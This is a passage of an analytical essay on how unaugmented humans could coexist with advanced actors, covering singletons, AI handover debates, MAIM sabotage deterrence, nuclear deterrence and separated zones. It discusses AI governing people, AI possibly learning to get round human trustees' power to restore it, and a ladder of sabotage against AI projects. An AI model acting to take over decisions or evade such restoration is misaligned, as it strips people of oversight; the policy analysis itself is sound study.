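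Any government can tax and subsidise. Bostrom thinks only a singleton could keep doing so, because a country that held back its most productive agents would fall behind one that did not, and selection would resume between countries. Countries that foresaw this might drop the policy before they lost anything.

The table suggests that this depends on how much the policy slows growth. A country that held the human share at 50% would face a rival 27 times its size after thirty years and would probably have to give in. At 1%, the rival would be only 6% larger after thirty years and 1.9 times as large after three centuries. Even the 6% difference could matter in a very close race, but few governments abandon a popular policy over a difference that small. So Bostrom's claim is strong for protection that slows growth a lot and weak for protection that barely slows it, at least over the next few generations.

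Bostrom's broad definition of a singleton also makes the claim easier to defend. If all countries taxed outsourcing and punished any that refused, Bostrom could call the arrangement a singleton, while Assadi would call it strong multilateral coordination. They therefore disagree less than they seem to. The practical question is how much central power such an arrangement needs.

### The fishers of Alanya

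The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people who share a resource can sometimes govern it themselves. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes the inshore fishery at Alanya, where about a hundred fishers had been fighting over the best places to set their nets. Over roughly a decade of trial and error, their cooperative worked out a rota for these places. Boats moved one place east each day from September to January and one place west each day after that, so everyone had a fair chance at the migrating fish.

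A made-up example with ten boats and ten fishing places shows how a rota can increase the total catch. Two places yield 100 kilograms of fish a day each, and the other eight yield 40 each. Without rules, two boats crowd into each good place, because each boat gets 50 kilograms there instead of 40. A third boat would get only 33, so the remaining six boats fish elsewhere and catch 40 each. Two places lie idle, and the total is 440. With a rota, every place has one boat and the total is 520.

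Cheating is also unattractive. A boat that intrudes on a good place gets 50 instead of 40, a gain of 10, while the rightful boat loses 50. The victim sees the intrusion and has good reason to object. If the other fishers make the cheating boat miss its next turn at a good place, it loses 60, so cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of this penalty is below one in six. In the real Alanya, disputes were few, and fishers settled most of them in the coffeehouse.

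The state still had a role. Turkish law gave cooperatives some authority over local arrangements, and the fishers lodged their lists with the mayor and the police. Ostrom's evidence shows that a central ruler need not write or police the rules, but it doesn't show that people need no government.

Known users, easy monitoring and repeated dealings all helped the fishers, and fast-changing actors weaken each of them:

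- The users of AI are only partly known. Governments can list the leading companies and chip factories, but not everyone who has downloaded a model.
- A fisher can see a boat in the wrong place, whereas algorithm research may leave nothing for a rival to see.
- The fishers expected to meet again next season on similar terms. An actor that expects a breakthrough to put it beyond its rivals' reach has little reason to care what they will do afterwards.

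The loss of repeated dealings is probably the most damaging. In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a player who races alone gets 5. If the players meet repeatedly, and each will race for good once the other has done so, racing alone gains a player 2 immediately and loses 2 in every later round. A player therefore does better by racing unless each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another on the same terms.

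Ostrom also described a fishery at Bodrum, Turkey, where self-government failed. Large trawlers worked the same waters as small boats, and newcomers kept arriving to profit from the tourist trade. A trawler that can catch the fish offshore doesn't need a turn at the good fishing spots, so the small-boat fishers can't put pressure on its crew by denying them one.

### Trade measures in the Montreal Protocol

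In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut their use of CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Countries that stayed out risked losing trade, because members had to stop importing CFCs from most non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. Members also set up a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations belonged. Countries have since phased out nearly 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls.

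Suppose one of ten similar countries gains 4 by staying outside the treaty and continuing to use CFCs, but loses 1 for each member that refuses to trade with it. If three others have joined, it loses 3 and is still better off outside. Once five have joined, it would lose 5, so it is better off joining too. If it depends less on trade and loses only 0.4 per refusal, it stays out even after the other nine have joined, because its total loss is 3.6.

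Nobody can say exactly how much the trade measures contributed, since industry was also developing affordable substitutes. Still, the treaty is the best evidence that a powerful central ruler isn't needed, because it dealt with a worldwide problem without one. Scientists were also able to detect violations. In 2018 they reported that the air contained more of one banned CFC than legal sources could explain. They later traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

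Neither advantage carries over fully to AI. Countries that want to build leading models still depend on a few chip factories, so exclusion from trade would hurt them now, but it would hurt much less if an AI-run economy could make its own chips. An experiment on a private computer also leaves no trace comparable to CFCs in the atmosphere.

### What could go wrong

The first danger on Bostrom's own list is a singleton that turns out badly. If any government has a 10% chance of becoming a lasting tyranny, the average person faces that same 10% risk whether the world has ten equal governments or one. But with ten, there would almost certainly be somewhere to flee to. East Germans, for example, could watch West German television, and in 1989 thousands left through Hungary. Bostrom notes that rivals also correct a failing state by overtaking it or by passing on better technology.

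A well-meaning authority's mistake might be as hard to undo as tyranny. For example, the authority could decide that leaving a child unaugmented was neglect. The farmers would then fail the third test of coexistence, and the parents would have no other country to move to. Bostrom replies that a good singleton could preserve different societies inside its borders and intervene very little in daily life. That is possible, but those societies would exist only with its permission. Surveillance and mind control could also let the singleton prevent all internal opposition, which might make its rule permanent.

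Founding a single authority could start a war, because states that expect to lose their independence have a reason to fight while they can. In 1946, the superpowers could not agree even on a limited authority. The American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed an international body to control dangerous atomic work, with no veto over punishments. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first, and the plan failed.

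Bostrom considers whether a singleton might form at the end of a war between alliances. Less efficient agents might survive such a war by joining the side that goes on to win, and members might by then be able to bind themselves permanently to their allies. But an alliance would want something in return for its protection, and the farmers may have little to offer.

Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, pointing to the long growth of political units from bands to states and international bodies. The record is more mixed, since the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now, largely because empires broke up. Bostrom predicts a singleton without recommending one, because it would reduce some risks but make permanent worldwide oppression more likely.

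### Should AI make the decisions?

People in the AI industry now argue about one kind of singleton, a superintelligent machine. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Supporters, who often cite self-driving cars, argue that once AI prevents disasters better than people can, refusing it control would be irrational or even unethical. Mills cited past remarks by Dario Amodei about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and his suggestion that AI systems might one day distribute economic resources. Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions.

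Amodei rejected the view the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he thought would be wrong even if it were more efficient. He also called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He had mixed views on letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and said that AI's role in building its successors might need limits.

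The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thinks that Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders make it reasonable to infer support for a handover. Axios stood by its report, while Anthropic said it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

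The rival executives publicly took much the same position as Amodei. Alexandr Wang of Meta opposed a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have "agency over the future". Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating such slogans "without actually doing anything different in their products".

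Many insiders seem to expect AI to rule without wanting it to. Dean Ball of OpenAI calls this a "silent consensus", based on a belief that the outcome is inevitable rather than good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). In *Handing over humanity*, an unnamed employee of a large AI company told Teslo (2026) that he would prefer not to be ruled by AI, but could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed.

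Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task is useful, but a system that starts out doing a task may end up governing. Suppose the farmers let an AI system divide the valley's water each morning. At first they can check its figures and overrule it. Twenty years later nobody remembers how to run the sluices, and the system in effect decides who can farm. By contrast, a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination, and a regulator can take the car off the road. To tell whether an AI system has begun to govern, someone could ask whether people can still choose its goals and take it out of service.

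Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks that if people build superintelligence, every alternative to AI rule is either worse or too unstable to last. If he is right, a promise to keep people in charge of superintelligence would do little good, and the most useful central authority would be one that stopped anyone from building it. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for machines that replace people. An authority that asked voters first would answer that objection, but the vote would have to include people in every country.

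### How unaugmented humans could keep a say

Bostrom suggests that a singleton's inhabitants, or representatives they elect, could decide its goals. If each mind had one vote, a mind whose copies doubled every month could outvote all unaugmented humans in less than three years. To protect them, a constitution would have to limit the votes of copies or reserve seats for unaugmented people.

Reserved seats are a weak protection by themselves. New Zealand gave Māori four seats in parliament in 1867. Their members could speak against laws but not stop them, and Māori lost much of their remaining land over the following decades.

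A veto is stronger, but it can keep an authority from acting. Bosnia's 1995 constitution lets each of the country's three main peoples block laws that threaten its vital interests, which has often caused deadlock. An authority meant to stop a dangerous experiment within hours could not work with such delays. Unaugmented humans might instead have a veto only over measures that threatened their survival, took the resources they live on, or forced them to augment.

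The authority would also have to obey the veto, though a singleton can by definition defeat any challenge. Bostrom proposes that people who alter their own minds make "safety pacts" that let trusted agents reverse changes the original person would not have approved. An authority run partly by AI could similarly give human trustees the power to restore an earlier version of the system. The trustees would need to know that the restoration would work and that the system had not learned to get round it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science, and trustees in that position could not use their power well.

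Another safeguard is to make the authority's powers expire unless an assembly of unaugmented people renews them. The length of the term matters. If the enforcers' abilities double every three years, they will be about ten times as capable at the end of a ten-year term as at the start. A three-year term would let the assembly reconsider after a single doubling, while unaugmented people still had some chance of enforcing a refusal.

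## Mutual threats and strong defences

People who refuse augmentation don't need anyone's permission if trying to overrule them would fail or do too much harm to whoever tried. Suppose unaugmented farmers live in a valley that their technologically advanced neighbours want. The farmers could deter an attack by threatening to open their dam and flood the neighbours' data centre, or defend the valley with a barrier that no machine can cross. The barrier would work whatever the neighbours believe or agree to, whereas deterrence requires them to believe the threat and care about the data centre, and a treaty requires their continuing consent.

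Strong defences would therefore avoid the problems of inspection and trust that weaken treaties, and the neighbours could advance as fast as they liked. But the defensive advantage would have to keep growing. Suppose the two sides start with equal resources, the neighbours' resources double every three years, and taking the valley requires 100 times the resources needed to hold it. The neighbours would have enough to take it after about 20 years, or about 30 if the ratio were 1,000 to one, though they might still decide that it wasn't worth the effort.

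A good defence can also deter, since few people attempt an attack they expect to fail. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, notes in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that this works only if attacking costs something. A hacking attempt that costs $100 and has a one-in-a-million chance of stealing $1 billion is still worth making, because the expected gain is $1,000.

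### How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would work

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other through mutual assured destruction. Each could have absorbed a nuclear attack and still destroyed the attacker. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a counterpart for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that tried to dominate other states through superintelligence would expect them to sabotage its project before it succeeded.

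Rivals would have a reason to intervene whether they feared that the winner would dominate them or that it would lose control of the AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore expect sabotage whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, and want the policy to make sabotage more predictable.

States would watch one another's chips, data centres and leading scientists, at first mainly by spying. The clearest trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. AI tools that only assist human researchers would not count. A state that saw a rival approaching a recursion could respond in steps:

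1. Steal details of the project.
2. Secretly tamper with the training, so that the new model performs badly.
3. Openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply by hacking.
4. Destroy the data centre with missiles.
5. Threaten the rival's other assets.

The rival could end the escalation at any step by giving up the recursion, and each step would be a warning that a worse one might follow. States would discuss these steps in advance, so that nobody mistook an attack on a data centre for the start of a general war. They would build data centres far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer people, and use inspections to tell a dangerous project from one that only runs chatbots. They would also avoid hardening their projects so heavily that rivals thought they were preparing a bid for dominance.

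Under MAIM, unlike mutual assured destruction, the attack comes before the harm. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the victim need not know who sabotaged its project, because the prospect of losing the project is the deterrent.

### Objections and replies

David Abecassis of MIRI objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months or years, and that better monitoring would let states set earlier limits. They also argue that a threat does not need a precise threshold. American generals, for example, have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no rival has tested where that limit lies.

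That comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, but a company can hand its research over to AI one task at a time. If AI does 60% of the work this year and 90% the next, it is hard to say when sabotage becomes justified. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single moment would justify an attack.

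Rivals may also misjudge each other's progress. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that projects may be spread over many sites and that better algorithms are hard to spot. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less computing power than they expected. Spies who got close enough to judge a project could also steal its methods and so speed up the race.

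False alarms would be common if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose one project in fifty is dangerous, and spies flag 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. Only about 16% of the alarms would be real. If inspections cut the share of harmless projects flagged to 1%, about 65% of the alarms would be real. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM gives states a reason to accept inspections. They are right about the race, but a policy of sabotage makes each false alarm more harmful and also gives states a reason to hide their projects.

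Critics also doubt that sabotage would work. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, point out that data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, that most AI companies have poor security, and that chip supply chains are fragile. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, so such attacks are possible, but neither of those countries has nuclear weapons. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

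Even effective sabotage might not deter a state from pursuing superintelligence. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had argued earlier that a state whose project is sabotaged loses roughly what it would have lost by stopping voluntarily, so it may as well try. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, the project costs 20, and rivals would stop it with probability q. The state expects 100(1 − q) − 20, so trying is worthwhile unless q is above 0.8. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would force the state to spend heavily on protection. If that raised the cost to 60, any q above 0.4 would deter the state, though the protection would also make sabotage less likely to succeed.

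The most serious danger is nuclear war. If a project withstood hacking and secret sabotage, its rivals would have to give up or fire missiles at a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and that a visible burst of AI progress might frighten a government as much. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the danger is real but attribute it to the AI race. They argue that without agreed steps, frightened states would strike earlier and with less warning.

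Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic that kept the peace during the Cold War. Neither side could gain from striking first then, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal response. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while they disperse and protect their own and prepare society for AI-assisted attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down.

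Resilience would make a preventive attack less attractive, but it would also protect a reckless developer from everyone else. Whether strong defences are safer than mutual threats depends partly on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. If progress is gradual, states have time to adapt and little reason to attack each other. But if one project could get far ahead in a few months, well-protected data centres would leave its rivals with no good way to stop it.

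### Preventive attack

A preventive attack aims to weaken a rival before it becomes more dangerous. RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* considers three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely in all of them. It finds an attack more likely when a state wants to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when its rivals want to prevent one. This makes sense because a monopolist is stronger today than it expects to be once its rivals catch up. The danger of war would therefore continue after a state won the race.

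Mueller describes three ways to discourage such attacks. A state can protect its AI industry, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive, for instance by sharing technology. Protection is expensive even if no attack comes. Threatening retaliation is cheaper, but the victim has to know who attacked, which is difficult after subtle sabotage. Threatening only the attacker's AI projects may not be enough, since a state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own projects to destroy better ones.

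The methods can also work against each other. Sharing technology may reassure a rival but make it more capable of attacking, and a state cannot fully protect its data centres while leaving them exposed to show that it means no harm. China may not want to attack at all. Mueller suggests that it might let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy their work and apply it more effectively.

### Can a weak state deter a strong one?

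North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, and South Korea's central bank estimates that the North's economy is about a sixtieth the size of the South's. Yet no government seems likely to invade North Korea. Fearon, writing in the same volume as Mueller, attributes this to nuclear weapons. Before 1945, an army usually had to defeat its enemy's forces before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear state can destroy cities even while losing on the battlefield, so the size of its economy and army matters much less.

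Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than the United States cares about removing him, so he can outbid a far richer country.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike becomes worthwhile. Let V be what the attacker gains by disarming its enemy, π the probability of destroying all the enemy's weapons, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of the strike. The attacker breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, or

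V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

The table uses a retaliation cost of 1,000 and a strike cost of 1.

| Chance of destroying every weapon | Smallest gain that justifies attacking |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,002 |
| 90% | 112 |
| 99% | 11 |
| 99.9% | 2 |

Neither side's wealth appears in the formula, so a poor state can deter a rich one. But a more intelligent attacker might find more of the hidden weapons. If that raised its chance of success from 90% to 99%, a prize of 50 would become worth attacking for.

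North Korea's survival is only partial evidence that nuclear deterrence works. The country survived for more than fifty years before its first nuclear test in 2006, with artillery in range of Seoul and, from 1961, a defence treaty with China. Its weapons have also done little for ordinary North Koreans. North Korea would pass the first test of coexistence, survival, but fail the second, because its people remain poor and cannot choose how they live.

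Small communities could not safely copy nuclear deterrence. If a thousand of them had nuclear weapons, each with a 0.1% chance of an accidental launch every year, the chance of at least one such launch in a given year would be 63%. The farmers could instead rely on their state's weapons, which might deter a foreign army but would not stop their own government from taking the valley.

### Would superintelligence undo nuclear deterrence?

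Fearon argues that a state could cancel the effect of an enemy's nuclear weapons only by destroying all of them in one strike or stopping nearly all of them from arriving. He thinks AI is unlikely to achieve either. An attacker would need to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores at about the same time, using thousands of sensors, missiles and people that it could never test together. If success required 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, the whole attack would succeed only 37% of the time. Backup systems would improve those odds, but the enemy could reduce them by adding decoys.

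Missile defence has a similar weakness. If it became nearly perfect, a threatened state could smuggle small nuclear weapons into its enemy's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs. If AI could find submarines anywhere in the oceans, Russia could put submarines in Lake Baikal. Fearon also notes that even a highly intelligent AI cannot predict everything. If a general secretly chooses a route of attack by tossing a coin, the AI cannot predict the result without detailed information about the toss. Even a brilliant weapon design is useless until people or robots have built factories for it and soldiers have learned to use it.

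Fearon's argument suggests that the physical parts of deterrence would best survive a large gap in intelligence. A bomb stays as destructive, and the weaker side can still hide it, move it and choose its targets at random. The parts that depend on human judgement and electronic communication are more vulnerable. A weaker state could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, but Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run them. He considers such mind control fanciful, and says that if it existed, nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems.

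Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with the only superintelligence might well undermine nuclear deterrence. They worry more about how fast such a state could invent new weapons than about any particular weapon. Countermeasures take years to build, so a rival could protect itself against one breakthrough and then fall to the next. Rendall and colleagues cite Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh's view that superintelligence would have powers people have traditionally ascribed to gods. They suggest that humans guessing at its limits may be like gorillas wondering how people could defeat them. They also object that a threat is not improbable just because it is hard to imagine.

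Fearon has the stronger argument when the technological gap between two large states is a few years, because he can name a countermeasure for each known threat. His argument weakens if the gap keeps growing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* goes too far in the other direction by assuming that the loser of an AGI race could not retaliate at all, since that country will still have its nuclear weapons, at least for a time.

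False beliefs could cause a war even if Fearon is right. A government that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent may launch early in a crisis, or hand launch decisions to a machine. His argument is also limited to states that use AI, and he takes no position on AI systems that act for themselves. Threatening a city might not deter such a system, so people might have to threaten something it needed, such as its power supply.

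### The balance between attack and defence

Deterrence also fails against attackers nobody can identify. Fearon worries most that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological weapons, because among eight billion people more than one would try. Protection against such attackers depends on the offence–defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of defence.

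The same technology can help attackers or defenders. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine slow the Russian invasion. Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders in land warfare, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can detect them. AI-assisted hacking could also discourage attacks by making commanders doubt that their own equipment will work. Hendrycks and colleagues are less hopeful about biology and computer security, where an attacker may need to succeed only once while defenders have to protect everybody. Operators of essential services often take months or years to fix known software flaws.

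Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed in November 2023 that people speed up technologies that favour defence. He called this "d/acc", where the d can stand for "defensive" or "decentralised". His examples included vaccines, air filtration, secure software and tools for checking information. He pointed to Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay independent and govern itself locally. If technology could give other communities a similar advantage, they would not need a powerful world government to protect them.

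An air filter is a good example of a defensive technology because it removes many kinds of germ and is almost useless as a weapon. A community could install filters without knowing what its neighbours were doing in their laboratories. But filters do nothing against a missile, and each kind of attack needs its own defence. Companies also have little reason to develop protection for people who can't pay much for it. In January 2025 Buterin also suggested building AI hardware so that governments could, in an emergency, cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. His proposal would need the kind of central coordination he had hoped to avoid, which suggests that he did not expect defences to be ready in every case.

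### Testing the proposal on software flaws

AI that finds software flaws is a harder test than an air filter, because defenders can use it to repair programs and attackers can use it to break in. Suppose the program that runs a town's water pumps has 100 flaws, and an AI tool finds a tenth of the remaining ones each month. If defenders get the tool a year before attackers and repair each flaw as soon as it is found, 28 flaws remain when the attackers start. If each repair takes six months to reach the pumps, 53 remain. An attacker with the same tool would find about five of them in the first month and might need only one to break in.

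With prompt repairs and a four-year head start, fewer than one flaw would remain on average. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who study AI governance, have described this general pattern, where more investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. In practice, updates may keep adding flaws. Engineers can sometimes avoid this by proving mathematically that a small program has no flaws of a certain kind. If the proof is correct, a better flaw-finding tool would not help an attacker find one of that kind.

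Buterin's proposal could therefore work for this technology, but only if defenders get the tool first and install repairs quickly. A small water company with twenty-year-old equipment might be worse off after the tool's release, even if large technology companies became safer. Money to replace its old pump controllers might protect it more than a better tool would. The farmers could also disconnect their pumps from outside networks, as Fearon recommends for nuclear command systems, though they would have to walk to the pumps to operate them.

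## Separate territories and activities for those who advance and those who do not

Farmers who disconnect their pumps from outside networks have begun to separate themselves from their neighbours. They could go further and keep their neighbours' machines out of the valley. This would be separation by place, in which each group has its own territory and its own rules about technology. Separation by activity keeps the groups apart only for certain purposes. Chess players, for example, train with programs that no human can beat, but tournaments forbid them to consult one during a game.

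Separation places few limits on the advanced actors, who can develop whatever they like as long as they do it somewhere else. It therefore does nothing to stop them from racing one another.

### Reserving the Earth for humans

*Sanctuary for Humans*, a short online forum essay, proposes reserving the Earth, or the whole Solar System, for human beings forever. If people build safe superintelligence, they may have to decide whether to fill the universe with biological humans or with something stranger, such as digital minds. The proposal is mainly meant to help them think clearly about that choice. The stranger future might be much better, for instance if digital people could live equally good lives on a thousandth of the resources. But people who expect it to replace them can hardly judge it fairly. A guaranteed home would let them decide without fearing for their lives, and it would take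 up only one star system out of perhaps a septillion (10^24).

Reserving the whole Solar System for unaugmented humans would be a small sacrifice for the advanced actors only if they could reach other stars. Until they can, it would leave them with nothing to use. Reserving only the Earth would take less from them, but their factories and power stations are already there.

The proposal promises a home to people alive today, but it doesn't make clear whether the farmers' grandchildren would be included or who would enforce the promise. One reader replied that people could survive without controlling the future, since an AI that cared only slightly about them might let them live but keep everything else. A sanctuary would secure only survival and a place to live, though that could still count as coexistence.

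### Tegmark's machine, mixed and human-only zones

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) imagines an Earth divided into three kinds of zone. Superintelligent AIs own most of the machine zones, which contain factories and computers but no biological life. In the mixed zones, ordinary humans live among robots, enhanced people and uploaded minds. The human-only zones ban enhanced people and machines with human-level or higher general intelligence. Life there is much like life today, but with little poverty and cures for most diseases.

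This arrangement depends on property rights. The AIs have agreed on a single rule, the protection of private property, and they apply it to humans too. Early on, groups of humans agreed that nobody in their zones could sell property to non-humans. The AIs are now far richer than these humans, but the two economies interact so little that the difference hardly matters.

The ban on outside buyers keeps rents affordable for farmers, so it protects tenants as well as owners. But it also stops owners from selling their fields for a fortune, which is one reason Tegmark expects the arrangement to fail. The AIs could encourage political campaigns to allow sales, and even a committed opponent of technology might sell some land to save a sick child. If sales became legal and residents sold 1% of their remaining land each year, half of it would be gone in 69 years.

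Tegmark also sees no clear reason for the AIs to respect human property, since humans can do nothing that the AIs need. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has suggested that AIs would respect humans for having created them. Tegmark replies that people owe their existence to their genes but still use birth control. The balance of power among the AIs might not last either, because they could merge or the smartest could take over.

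Even without interference, low birth rates could empty the human-only zones. If each generation were two thirds the size of the last, a population of 8 billion would shrink to fewer than a thousand in 40 generations, or about 1,200 years. The growth of the Amish shows that a separate community can avoid this decline.

In another of Tegmark's scenarios, a single benevolent AI polices the boundaries. The AI divides the Earth into sectors, including a traditional one where people grow their own food. It bans weapons and violence everywhere and enforces each sector's local rules. Anyone who breaks a local rule can usually choose between the punishment and permanent exile from that sector. This would probably protect the farmers from their neighbours better than property rights would, though they would have no protection from the AI.

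These difficulties suggest that separation needs four things:

- a boundary that somebody can watch well enough to notice when people or machines cross it;
- no serious harm to one side from what the other does, whether through disease, pollution or rising prices;
- freedom to leave, with enough knowledge of the other side to make a real choice;
- a stronger party that keeps its word even when it could gain by breaking it.

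### A separate competition for enhanced athletes

The first Enhanced Games took place in Las Vegas on 24 May 2026. Athletes could openly take drugs that ordinary sport forbids, and the organisers promised to redefine human limits. Only one of the 22 events produced a world record, according to GearJunkie (2026). The Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev finished the 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, beating the official record by 0.07 seconds, or about a third of one percent, and won a $1 million bonus. He wore a suit designed by the organisers, so the drugs may not explain all of the improvement.

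Other results were slower than the publicity had suggested. Fred Kerley won the men's 100 metres in 9.97 seconds. That time would have placed him last in the 2024 Olympic final, where he took bronze (2 News, *Enhanced Games*, 2026). The winner of the women's race would not have advanced from several of the heats at the previous year's world championships (Mata, *Enhanced Games 2026*, 2026). Three of the winners were "clean" athletes, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Enhanced Games' sees just one world record broken as three 'clean' athletes* (2026).

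These results suggest that talent and training still matter more than today's enhancements among competitors already close to the human limit. An unaugmented athlete can still beat enhanced ones, though that may not last if the enhancements improve. The results don't show how much the drugs improve performance, because most of the world's best athletes stayed away and nobody compared the same people with and without the drugs.

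The governing bodies of sport tried to strengthen the boundary. World Aquatics, which governs swimming, called the event a "circus, built on short-cuts" (Muller 2026, *Enhanced Games*). In June 2025 it adopted a rule that excludes anyone who competes in, coaches at or endorses such an event. Sebastian Coe, the president of World Athletics, warned that runners who took part would face long bans. The organisers of the Enhanced Games sued World Aquatics and others for $800 million, but a federal judge in New York dismissed the case in November 2025.

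American law still limits what a governing body can do to block rival competitions. In January 2026 a jury in California found that World Aquatics had organised an illegal boycott of the International Swimming League, a rival competition that had nothing to do with drugs. TRACE International's *Wavemakers* (2026) reports that the jury awarded the league $1 instead of the $41 million it wanted. The verdict gives governing bodies a reason to show that they are excluding drug users to protect other athletes and not just a monopoly.

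There is a good argument for barring Enhanced Games athletes from ordinary sport. In mice, a short course of testosterone leaves muscles with extra cell nuclei for months, and those muscles later grow unusually fast. If people respond in the same way, an athlete could take drugs for the Enhanced Games, pass every test a year later and still have an advantage. Tegmark's human-only zones would also have to keep out people who had left and been enhanced, which would make the freedom to leave less valuable. Someone who left at twenty for a brain implant, for example, could not move home at forty to look after their mother unless surgeons could safely remove the implant.

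The effect of the Enhanced Games on ordinary sport is not yet clear. A separate event doesn't remove the temptation to cheat, because an Olympic medal is still valuable to an athlete who can hide drug use. The Games may also make drug use seem more normal to spectators. *We watched the first Enhanced Games live in Las Vegas* (Dowling and Thurston, 2026) describes the organiser, Enhanced Group, as a sports media and wellness company. *Clean Athletes Stole the Show at the Enhanced Games* (Front Office Sports, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Max Martin, announced afterwards that "we have arrived in mainstream culture", so the company presumably does not want enhancement to remain separate.

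Separation by activity also works only if organisers can tell who belongs in which group. Sports officials can test athletes for drugs, but no test reveals whether someone was selected as an embryo. A school that wanted to limit an exam to children who had not been selected would have to rely on what parents told it.

### Próspera, a zone with its own medical rules

Próspera is a private town on the Honduran island of Roatán. It is a ZEDE, a type of special zone that Honduras created in 2013 and that has broad freedom to set its own taxes and regulations. Businesses there can offer medical treatments that regulators elsewhere have not approved. One such business, the American company Minicircle, has sold DNA injections that make the body produce more follistatin, a protein that promotes muscle growth. The entrepreneur Bryan Johnson had the treatment in 2023, when it cost about $25,000. No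 large controlled trial has shown that it works.

The zone has also hosted Vitalia, which Foreign Policy In Focus' *Crypto Bros Are Trying to Bankrupt Honduras for Scuttling Their Private Cities* describes as a biotech initiative. Its supporters want to speed up longevity research by avoiding slow approval procedures.

A separate jurisdiction with looser rules is a reasonable place to take risks with one's own body, but not with other people's, because customers fly home after treatment and take its effects with them. This matters little for an injection that affects one adult. It would matter more if a clinic there edited embryos, because the children could grow up anywhere and the norm against heritable editing would have failed everywhere. An experiment that released a new germ would be worse still.

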